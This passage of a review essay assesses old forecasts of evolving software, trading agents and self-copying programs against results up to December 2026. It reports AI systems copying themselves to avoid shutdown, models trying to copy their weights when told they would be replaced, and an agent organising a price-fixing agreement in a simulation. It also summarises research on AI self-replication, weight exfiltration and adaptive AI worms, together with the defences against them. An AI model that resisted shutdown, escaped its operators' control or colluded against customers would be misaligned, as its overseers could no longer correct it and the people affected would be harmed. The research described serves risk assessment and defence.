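| Component-aware feedback | A record of how individual parts of a program affected its results | Faster and more consistent search on twelve document-ranking datasets |
| ELMER | A small model trained to make changes of a chosen size | Better progress than conventional mutation over 252 searches |
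| GAE | Further training of the model during the search | Mutations that improve as the search goes on |

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) switched off only the system's experiments, and the programs it produced got worse. This is good evidence that the experiments helped, though the total cost was about the same as for the simpler systems. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) returned to Friedberg's question of which parts of a program contribute to its success, and had the model read the answer before proposing its next change. *ELMER* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with genetic programming, because the methods it was compared with included the usual one of altering a program's syntax tree.

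Turing predicted in 1950 that an experimenter's insight would make a search by mutation and selection faster than natural evolution. That prediction has held, except that a language model now does much of the experimenter's work.

Selection may add less than the word "evolution" implies, because a good model that writes 1,000 programs independently will sometimes write an excellent one. A fair test must therefore compare evolution with the same number of independent attempts by the same model, just as Friedberg's machine was compared with random search. *AgenticEvolve*'s experiment did not make this comparison, since both versions used selection. Researchers still disagree about how to evaluate these searches, as the title of *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) indicates.

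Even so, the method is now being applied to practical problems. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) used it for tasks such as scheduling database transactions and renting cheap cloud computers without missing deadlines. In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers, according to Zhong (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT168. Customers choose the code to improve and set limits such as maximum memory, and the price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. These uses still involve problems with a clear score, as Koza had recommended. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) used teams of AI agents to improve algorithms for chemistry and fusion research, with computer-verified proof as an even stricter check.

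### Bred, written or grown

Most AI-written code comes from a model that writes, runs and corrects a program to fit a person's description, not from breeding. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code being added to its own software as of May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

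One of Anthropic's regular tests resembles breeding. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The goal and scoring are fixed, as in genetic programming, but Claude revises the code using its knowledge and the results of each trial, so it doesn't need a large population of random variants.

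The forecast that people would breed most software instead of writing it has failed. Mutation and selection work well where a computer can score the results with little computation, but they produce only a small share of the world's programs. AI-written code shouldn't count as a late success for breeding, because the models learned most of their design knowledge from code written by people.

Two related hopes did better. Kelly wrote that people could grow artificial intelligence instead of making it, and this *held by a different route*. Developers choose the data and the score, and training sets a language model's parameters, which nobody writes by hand. Some of that training resembles Friedberg's scheme, because the model attempts a task, an automatic check grades the attempt, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. Friedberg hoped for a machine that did not need precise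 instructions. This also *held by a different route*, because Anthropic's engineers now supply the goal and often leave the method to Claude, although they still choose which problems are worth solving.

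## Software agents that trade and act on their own

People paid for the computers that ran Koza's evolved circuits and Lenat's heuristics, and people decided which results to keep. In 1988 Mark Miller of Xerox PARC and Eric Drexler of MIT proposed that a market could both fund programs and select among them. Programs would buy their own computing time, sell their services, and run out of money if they cost more than they earned. Later forecasters expected programs to travel the internet making purchases, or to form an economy of their own.

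These forecasts differed widely in how much independence software would have. A program that spends its owner's money is a tool, however clever it is. A program that controls its own money is harder to stop, and one that uses its earnings to pay for copies of itself would be self-reproducing.

### Prices for processor time

*Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed a system in which every processor and disk has an owner that charges programs for using it. Each program passes its costs on to whoever requested the work, and may add a royalty for its author. Suppose a sorting program pays 3 cents for processor time and 1 cent for storage, and charges 5 cents. If demand raises the price of processor time to 5 cents, the program must charge more or stop, and stopping frees the processor for work that somebody values more highly. The system therefore doesn't need a central scheduler with information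 about what each program is for. Drexler and Miller worked out an auction for processor time and a system of negotiated payments for storage in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988).

Miller and Drexler took the argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that prices let a society use more knowledge than any one person has. They accepted that the overhead of accounting for very small transactions would exceed the benefit, so they expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", much like firms in a human economy.

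In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) described what they called a direct market, in which a successful program could buy more processing power for itself and make copies with small variations. When a business idea succeeds, by contrast, the money goes to the people who use it, and none of it buys the idea more human thinking. They thought a direct market would also fix a flaw in Lenat's Eurisko, in which one heuristic had reached the highest possible score by listing itself as a creator of every heuristic that scored well.

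Money prevents this trick because programs cannot create money by making claims. Suppose two useless programs have 50 cents each. In every round, each pays the other 10 cents and spends 1 cent on processor time. The payments between them cancel out, so the pair loses 2 cents a round and is broke after 50 rounds. But the argument does not cover a program that cheats paying customers. Miller and Drexler expected fraud, monopolies and business cycles to remain possible. They thought that monopolies and cycles might be severe or might not occur at all, so no outcome could contradict that prediction.

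Their papers appeared in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection edited by Bernardo Huberman, a physicist at Xerox PARC. Huberman and his colleague Tad Hogg were less confident that such systems would be stable. In their model, programs chose between computers using slightly outdated information, so they could all move to an idle machine at once, overload it, and then all leave. Huberman's group later built Spawn (1992), a market in which programs bid for time on idle workstations and could fund child programs to do part of the work. However, the programs spent money that people gave them rather than money they had earned.

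Miller and Drexler gave no dates, but some of their expectations are specific enough to check. They expected people to pay for each use of software instead of buying copies. To prevent illegal copying, they suggested keeping programs on a few secure machines that customers would reach over a network. Amazon has rented out computers this way since 2006, and AI companies charge other businesses for their models by the amount of text processed. The forecast held for computing power and AI services, but most household software moved to monthly subscriptions, which cost the same however much a customer uses them.

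They also expected royalties to encourage programmers to reuse each other's components. Programmers now reuse components constantly, but royalties are not the main reason, since most packages in registries such as npm are free.

Markets for processor time have a mixed record. Amazon began auctioning spare capacity in 2009, but in 2017 it replaced the bidding with smoother prices that it adjusts itself. In 1988, Miller and Drexler attributed the absence of computational markets partly to the small size of the systems, and expected markets to become desirable as systems grew. Data centres have since grown enormously, but central schedulers still assign most of the work inside them. This fits the remark about islands, though the islands turned out to be much larger than the proposal suggested.

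### Programs that travel to the data

In the mid-1990s, the Californian company General Magic promoted a different kind of agent, the mobile agent, a program that could stop partway through its work, move to another machine with its data, and continue from the same point. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, explained the company's Telescript technology with the example of deleting old files from a server. Normally, the user's computer requests a list of files and then sends a command to delete each one. Because every message gets a reply, deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages, or 102 for 50 files. With Telescript, the computer would send one message containing a small program, which would do all the deleting on the server.

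White imagined an electronic marketplace in which an agent would buy theatre tickets, then travel to a florist's server and order roses for the same evening. Each agent carried proof of which person or organisation it represented. Permits limited its lifetime, size and use of computing, and the system destroyed any agent that exceeded them. An agent could create others if its permit allowed, but had to share its allowance with them, so multiplying did not increase the total. These rules dealt with Bontchev's objections about consent and control much better than most proposals for useful viruses had.

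AT&T (1996) announced in July 1996 that it would close PersonaLink, its Telescript network, less than two years after opening it, as part of a shift to the internet. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996) had reported that PersonaLink had attracted little business and that no other commercial online service used Telescript. In *Back to the Future*, a former insider recalled that the company had expected "legions of agents that would travel the world on their users' behalf", a forecast that *failed* for Telescript.

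In *Mobile Agents*, Chess, Harrison and Kershenbaum (1996) examined the supposed advantages of mobile agents one by one and found that, with one narrow exception, other methods could do everything mobile agents could. They also warned that servers would need secure places to run visiting programs and some way of controlling epidemics. They still thought the advantages together made a good case for one general framework. Their judgement of the separate advantages *held*, but their hope for the framework *failed*.

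Kotz and Gray (1999), in *Mobile Agents and the Future of the Internet*, still expected major internet sites to accept mobile agents within a few years. That prediction also failed. In September 2000, Kotz, Gray and Harrison met other specialists over dinner in Zurich to discuss what had gone wrong. Kotz, Gray and Rus (2002), in *Future Directions for Mobile-Agent Research*, reported that there was no "killer application" and that few researchers had measured whether mobility improved performance. Researchers also had no general way to protect an agent from the computer running it, which can read and alter the agent's code, a serious flaw when the agent carries its owner's spending instructions.

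The Zurich group advised researchers to work on mobile code in general. Mobile code did become universal, but it mostly travels in the opposite direction to the one White emphasised, with websites sending small JavaScript programs to the user's browser. Faster networks also made it less important to reduce the number of messages sent. Harrison and Jeff Bradshaw made the best forecast of the evening, suggesting that software might run on a provider's computers and reach users over the internet. They were right, and the personal agents of 2026 also work this way.

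### Kephart's economy of agents

Jeffrey Kephart modelled the spread of computer viruses at IBM before turning to software agents in the late 1990s. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (2000), Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald forecast that "billions" of agents would be trading with people and each other within a decade. The agents would work like miniature businesses, buying information, improving it and selling it on, but their human owners would receive the profits. In *Software agents and the route to the information economy* (2002), Kephart wrote that humans would soon no longer be the only economic species. As evidence that software could trade competently, he described laboratory auctions in which bidding agents did better than people.

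Kephart and his colleagues did not assume that an economy of agents would run smoothly. They simulated five sellers of the same book, with production costs set to zero. A quarter of the buyers checked one seller's price, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The most that buyers would pay was spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team tried three pricing rules:

| Rule, when all five sellers use it | How it sets the price | Average profit per seller |
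|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Draws a random price from a calculated distribution | 0.0129 |
| Short-sighted | Takes the highest immediate profit, given rivals' current prices | 0.0337 |
| Trial and error | Keeps moving the price the same way until profit falls | 0.0387 |
| For comparison: a cartel | Everyone charges 0.5 | 0.0500 |

The short-sighted sellers fell into endless price wars because the cheapest seller gets 65% of the market: all the buyers who compare five prices, two fifths of those who compare two, and one fifth of those who check only one. (The team wrote 80%, but 65% matches its other figures.) The most expensive seller keeps only 5%, the buyers who looked nowhere else. Undercutting is therefore profitable until the price falls to about 0.02, when a seller earns just as much by charging 0.5 to the few buyers who don't compare. One seller then goes back to 0.5, the others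 undercut it, and the cycle starts again.

Trial and error earned the most when every seller used it, but each seller had a reason to switch to the short-sighted strategy. A single short-sighted seller among four trial-and-error sellers earned 0.0690, while the others' earnings dropped to 0.0225. If all the sellers switched, they were all worse off. Kephart and colleagues also found that the seller that changed its prices fastest made the most money, and concluded that an arms race in speed seemed inevitable.

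In a market with two sellers, programs that learned from experience to value future profits earned more than short-sighted ones. The learning programs earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97% of what a cartel would make, compared with 0.0892 each for the short-sighted programs. The learning programs still had price wars, but ended them before prices fell below 0.44.

*Agents on the Web* (2000) reported that some simulated retailers went out of business, and suggested that the simulations previewed the future of electronic commerce. The simulated buyers chose whichever retailer sold the book for the least. Real shops also compete on delivery and reputation, so the simulations were better evidence of what could go wrong than of how prices would move in an ordinary market.

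### What fast trading produced

The forecast of billions of agents within a decade failed. By 2010 programs were making enormous numbers of trades, but most belonged to financial and advertising firms, and few resembled small businesses buying from and selling to each other. Kephart and colleagues had also expected price-comparison services to charge sellers' programs for each query, but those services kept earning most of their money from advertising and commissions.

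The forecasts about pricing did much better. As predicted, online retailers came to rely on programs that reprice goods automatically, because people could not keep up with so many products. Sometimes the programs reacted to each other in unintended ways. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found two Amazon sellers asking millions of dollars for a book about fruit flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and the higher one peaked at $23,698,655.93. Prices rose instead of falling as they would in a price war, but Kephart's team had warned about the cause, which was that each program based its price on the other's.

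Later research supports the results for learning sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) used the same learning method in a different simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Automated sellers that avoid price wars may therefore be a greater risk to shoppers than those that start them.

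The arms race in speed was most obvious in finance, where firms compete to trade in millionths of a second. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced this "flash crash" partly to a program selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped prices recover.

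Others have disputed how much of the crash the large order caused. Even so, the crash bore out the warning that fast agents could together harm a market without any of them malfunctioning. Huberman and Hogg had expected instability for a similar reason: programs would react to a situation that other programs had already changed.

Online advertising is probably the closest thing to Kephart's economy of software agents. When someone opens a web page, a program acting for the site offers the ad space, and advertisers' programs bid for it within about a tenth of a second. Kephart and colleagues had thought that banner advertisements could not support an economy of agents, because agents do not read them. But people still read them, and selling their attention became one of the largest markets run by software. Kephart and colleagues were right that ever-faster repricing would tend to lead to an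 auction for each sale.

### Programs that hold money

Share-trading programs spend their firms' money, but blockchains, which are shared records kept by many computers, let programs control funds directly. On Ethereum, which launched in 2015, a program called a smart contract can have its own balance, and nobody can move the money except as the code allows. Every instruction also has a price, and users bid against each other to have their transactions processed. This arrangement is the closest thing in wide use to the market Miller and Drexler described.

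Some contracts run exchanges. Uniswap, a well-known example, holds reserves of two currencies and sets prices by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. If it holds 100 units of each, the product is 10,000. If a buyer pays in 25 units of the first currency, that reserve rises to 125, so the second must fall to 80, and the buyer receives 20 units (ignoring fees). The contract does this without a manager, but it cannot act until someone sends it a transaction and pays for the processing. The people who deposited the reserves can also withdraw them.

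Other programs trade on these exchanges for their owners. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) found such programs outbidding each other for earlier places in the queue of transactions, another form of the race for speed.

Miller and Drexler expected software to prevent theft as reliably as physics prevents travel faster than light. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The blockchain ran the fund's code as written, but the code did not do what the investors thought. Most Ethereum users then agreed to rewrite the record and reverse the loss. The forecast that built-in rules would eliminate theft failed, and people had to judge the dispute themselves, which Miller and Drexler had hoped would be unnecessary.

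Plantoids are a small example of reproduction from earnings. The artist and legal scholar Primavera De Filippi has been making these metal sculptures of plants, which collect donations in cryptocurrency, since 2015. When one has received enough, its contract pays an artist to build another, and donors help choose the design. This comes close to the direct market and to Miller and Drexler's idea that programs might hire people, although people do all the building and choose all the variations.

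### Personal agents and automated shops

By 2026, ordinary people could have an agent much like the one White had imagined. OpenAI launched its personal agents, Dots, in September and extended them to customers paying $20 a month on December 2. Dots can browse, email and shop without waiting for instructions, using accounts the customer has connected, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million account holders in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026).

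If White's marketplace is read as a forecast that people would send software to run their errands, it has held up, but with different technology. The agent stays in its company's data centre and exchanges messages with other services, the arrangement Telescript was supposed to replace. It uses a language model to interpret ordinary requests, so shops and customers did not all have to adopt a special programming language.

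Agents have also been tested on running a business, which is harder than running errands. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and paid Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided losses. Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts a vending business with $500. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with about $8,000 on average. In a version with competing agents, the model organised an agreement to keep prices high, almost the same result that Kephart's learning sellers had reached without being able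 to communicate.

Experiments with many agents have found other problems. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents shopping for simulated customers tended to accept the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from replying quickly than from having a good product. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four simulated settings, a group sharing limited resources did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. These are simulations, and real customers may complain or switch agents, but the results still support Kephart's view that testing agents one at a time reveals little about how a market of them will behave.

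### Who keeps the earnings

| Software | Acts for an owner | Holds its own resources | Reproduces from its earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawn programs | Yes | Only a budget from a sponsor | No, children share the budget |
| Telescript agents | Yes | Only an allowance | No, new agents share the allowance |
| Pricing, share-trading and advertising programs | Yes | No | No |
| Blockchain trading programs | Yes | No, the owner controls the funds | No |
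| Uniswap contracts | No single owner | Yes, but depositors can withdraw | No |
| Plantoids | No, they follow the artist's rules | Yes, from donations | Yes, with people building and choosing |
| Dots and Muse | Yes | No | No |
| Claude's shop | Yes | Only a balance its company provided | No |

Miller and Drexler's direct market is *too vague to score*, because they described what programs could do and gave no date. By December 2026 nobody had documented a commercial program that kept its profits and spent them on varied copies of itself without a person's approval. The technical obstacles had become much smaller, since a program could hold cryptocurrency and rent a computer online. (Whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines is a separate question.)

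Ownership explains the gap better than technology does. An owner whose trading program makes money can start a second copy in minutes, and has little reason to let the program make that decision or keep the profits. Profitable software multiplies and unprofitable software disappears, much as Miller and Drexler expected, but people decide what to copy and collect the money.

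## AI systems that copy themselves

By 2026 a program with its own money could rent a computer online. To reproduce there, it would also have to install and start a copy of itself, which some AI systems can now do. *Autonomous replication* means that an AI system obtains computing resources and runs copies of itself on them without human help.

An AI system of this kind has two main parts, and a working copy needs both. The weights are a very large file containing the model's trained parameters. The harness is an ordinary program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results to the model. As in von Neumann's design, the system first copies the weights as plain data and only then uses them.

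### What replication requires

In 2023 the evaluation group METR wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", and divided it into acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to unfamiliar obstacles. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, uses four steps:

1. Obtain resources, such as computing power.
2. Get the model's weights out of the place where its developer keeps them.
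3. Install and run the model on new computers.
4. Keep it running there for a long time.

RepliBench has 86 tasks in 20 families. Black and colleagues tested five leading models on it and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded on many components and were improving rapidly.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time, and an AI system trying to escape might not get ten attempts.

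### Copying to an open machine

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). They combined 32 open-weight models with the same harness and told each system to replicate itself onto a virtual machine it could already reach. The systems had to log in, transfer the files, and start the model and harness without being told how. A trial succeeded if the new model and harness both answered requests and the copy could keep running without the original.

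Eleven of the 32 systems could copy themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. Each system had ten trials, so these rates represent one success and seven successes. The difference is probably real, but the exact rates are very uncertain. Size was not the only factor, because a model with 32 billion parameters also reached 70%, according to Air and colleagues.

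OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently judged that their own models posed little risk of self-replication, although those models ranked well above the ones tested at Fudan. Pan and colleagues suspected that differences in the harness explained the disagreement, and complained that the companies had not published enough detail about theirs. The Fudan task was also easier than RepliBench as a whole. The systems already had access to their own weights and to a target, and most of the work was copying files, installing missing software and fixing errors. A person could have written a short script to do the same, but the systems worked out the procedure themselves, which was new.

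Pan and colleagues reported that in a further test, some systems discovered during unrelated work that people intended to shut them down, and copied themselves without being told to. These cases show that this can happen in a scenario built to encourage it.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research in Berkeley, California, added the break-in that the Fudan test had left out. Each target ran a web application with one easy security flaw and no other defences. A prompt told the AI agent to break in and install a working model and harness there. The results for the first target were as follows:

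| Agent | Weights it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |

(Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the numbers 27B and 122B give their size in billions of parameters.)

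The 81% figure does not measure self-replication. Claude and GPT could not copy themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own servers, so they installed a Qwen model instead, which had only Qwen's abilities. Only the two Qwen rows in the table are for systems that copied themselves.

The Claude results are still useful as a measure of progress at the task. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, succeeded in 81%. Air and colleagues take these results as a rough guide to what open-weight models will be able to do as they catch up.

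A population also needs copies that can make further copies. Starting from a machine infected in an earlier run, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded against a second target in 9% of runs and against a third in 6%. The researchers restarted each stage from a saved success, so the chance of completing all three in a row is the 19% success rate against the first target multiplied by 9% and 6%, or about one in a thousand.

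Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a chain from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers started it once, and it then ran without human help. They had set up the vulnerable machines themselves and arranged for each copy to find the next machine under the same name.

While these abilities improved, some companies gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. By contrast, the Shanghai AI Laboratory still treated self-replication as one of five critical risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

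### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto described a worm that chose its method of attack for each machine (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The team built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices, and ran the worm on it 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1, and put a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

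The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single powerful graphics processor. Most machines were too weak to run it, so the worm was designed so that copies on those machines would query a model on a stronger infected one. This answers part of Spafford's 1994 objection that an adaptable virus would be too large for most computers, because only a few infected machines have to hold the model.

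Patching a single flaw would stop an older worm like WannaCry, but this one could look for another way in. It could also use flaws discovered after its model was trained. When the team added three machines with such flaws and supplied the published information about the flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

However, the network was easy to break into. Every machine had at least one flaw planted by the researchers, and none ran antivirus or active firewall software. The model also kept making errors when installing copies, so the team wrote tools that handled most of the installation. In the main runs, all the copies used a shared model service outside the test network because the team had only 30 graphics processors. In a separate test that also required installing the model, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

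### Multiplying the steps

An attempt to infect a machine succeeds only if every step does. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, put the Toronto worm's success rates at about 80% for finding a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for installing a copy. Each rate applies to attempts that passed the step before, so the chance of completing all three is:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

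Nearly two thirds of the worm's attempts fail, even though none of its individual success rates is below one half. Its 88% success rate at replication alone would overstate its overall ability more than twofold.

The 53% is roughly an average over machines, each weighted equally. Guan and colleagues also give a rate of 44% over all attempts, which is lower because difficult machines received more attempts. Multiplying that 44% by their 82% for finding flaws and 88% for the last step gives about 32%, assuming the 44% excludes attempts that never found the flaw. If each copy has to bring its own model, the last step succeeds 69% of the time instead of 88%, and Clark's 37% becomes 29%.

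The worm could retry machines it had failed to infect. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, two attempts per machine would infect 60% of machines and five would infect 90%. The worm reached only 62% in a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder to infect than others and that retrying helped less on those. On a real network, each failed attempt would also give defenders another chance to notice the worm.

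### Cheap devices

Palisade's and Toronto's models needed expensive processors. In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic asked whether a worm could run on cheap household devices instead. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describes several experiments.

In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, researchers split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes because no single box could hold it. The boxes cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together they produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of requests to its model for each target. If infecting a device took 100,000 tokens,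 a group of boxes would need about three days at that speed.

The third experiment tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the machines required no login and were too small to run the model, so it directed the copying from a separate server. This was not complete self-replication by the Fudan standard, because switching off that server would have stopped every copy from spreading further.

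A small model could set up software on unfamiliar hardware, a medium-sized one could run very slowly on TV boxes, and a large one could spread across imitation devices, but nobody showed one model doing all three.

Nolan reported that small models did better at the setup task when earlier copies had written notes for them. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time. This resembles the inheritance that Farmer and Belin imagined in 1990, in which an organism deliberately passes on something useful it has learned. It is a way for copies to improve without random mutation. But the notes only gave later copies more information without changing the model itself, and the test was built for the purpose, so the result is too limited to change the verdict on Farmer and Belin's forecast.

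### What the critics dispute

The most common objection is that the targets were too easy. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a writer at The Register made similar criticisms. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared test environments like Palisade's to "soft jelly" in a comment reprinted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. O'Reilly expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

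The researchers had conceded much of this. Zhou and Freeman called their result an upper bound because of the missing login, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Guan and colleagues wrote that they had not shown that their worm could find rare vulnerable machines in a well-defended network. Kurtzer is right about what Anthropic demonstrated, but easy targets also exist outside laboratories. WannaCry, for example, spread through machines whose owners had not installed an available patch. The tests do not show how common such machines are or how long they stay vulnerable.

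Kurtzer also objected that the researchers told the programs to spread. This matters a great deal to anyone who fears that an AI system will escape on its own initiative. Air and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system can replicate and whether it tends to, and say that they measured only whether it can. They cite some evidence about the tendency. More than half of the models tested in a 2025 study tried to replicate when their work came under pressure, and some models in a 2024 study tried to copy their weights after learning that people would replace them. Kurtzer's objection doesn't apply to the danger that a person will release a worm on purpose, because that person would supply the instruction.

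Size is an obstacle to copying the most capable models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that large would take up more than 5,000 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take more than four days, and running it would require a data centre. Qwen3.6-27B, at two bytes per parameter, is 54 gigabytes and would take 72 minutes to send over the same connection. Smaller models are easier to move but make more mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

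Small models keep improving, and many weak devices can share one model, but defenders can find a shared model and switch it off. The Toronto design reduces this weakness by running the model on several infected machines, so copies of the software could switch to another machine if one were shut down.

The Toronto worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for. Guan and colleagues gave it no means of hiding, but warned that an attacker could. They also said that the worm would spread much less in a network divided into separate parts, which their test network was not. An outside assessment, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), considered the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It added that isolating machines, cancelling stolen passwords and patching still interrupt the spread. This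 suggests that ordinary defences would work against this worm, but nobody has tested them against one designed to avoid them.

### How quickly defenders must act

Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to spread slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. Like a disk virus, it would die out if people removed copies faster than new ones appeared.

Suppose the number of copies would double every three days if nobody removed any. Each copy then makes new ones at an average rate of ln 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.231 a day, which is one every 4.3 days. The population doubles sooner than that because the new copies also make copies. A copy that lasts 4.3 days makes one new copy on average, so the population shrinks if the average lifetime is shorter than that. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

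| Average time until removal | Trend | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Halves every 2.6 days | Fewer than 1 |
| 4 days | Halves every 37 days | About 570 |
| 4.3 days | Steady | About 1,000 |
| 5 days | Doubles every 22 days | About 2,500 |
| 10 days | Doubles every 5.3 days | About 51,000 |
| Never | Doubles every 3 days | About 1,000,000 |

The limit is about 1.44 times the doubling time. For Slammer it was only 12 seconds. For an AI worm that doubles every three days it is a little over four days, which gives a competent security team a good chance of stopping the worm. O'Reilly's confidence in monitoring is reasonable for a company that watches its network. It is less reassuring for TV boxes, because their owners may not notice an infection for months and even 10 days is much too slow.

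The three-day figure and steady doubling are both assumptions. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network, and the number of infected machines at first grew roughly linearly rather than exponentially. A growing worm might also fall behind steady doubling, or it might speed up with better models and hardware. It can also reinfect cleaned machines unless someone fixes the flaw it used, and an adaptive worm may find another.

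### Forecasts with dates

Zhou and Freeman's main forecast, which they call rough, is that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast is not yet due, with less than a month left. If small models miss the date because they improve more slowly, the forecast will not strictly have failed, because its condition will not have been met. The miss should still count against it, since the date was based entirely on the expected rate of progress.

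Whether this forecast has come true also depends on the test. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Yet Qwen3.6-27B had already completed Palisade's chain in May, on powerful processors and against different targets. By Palisade's test, the forecast arguably came true before Anthropic published it. The fair test is Anthropic's own, which would require a small model to reach all eight machines about as reliably as GLM-5.2 did.

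Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, about a related danger. They asked when a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with AI for three months, would be able to develop an "elite exploit". Such an exploit spreads without any action by the user, gives an attacker extensive control and works against widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya depended on tools of this kind. The median expert forecast was 2031, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2029.

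The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a large improvement in developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now say the dates "appear conservative", meaning too late. They don't think anyone has reached the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would reach it.

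| Forecast | Date | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
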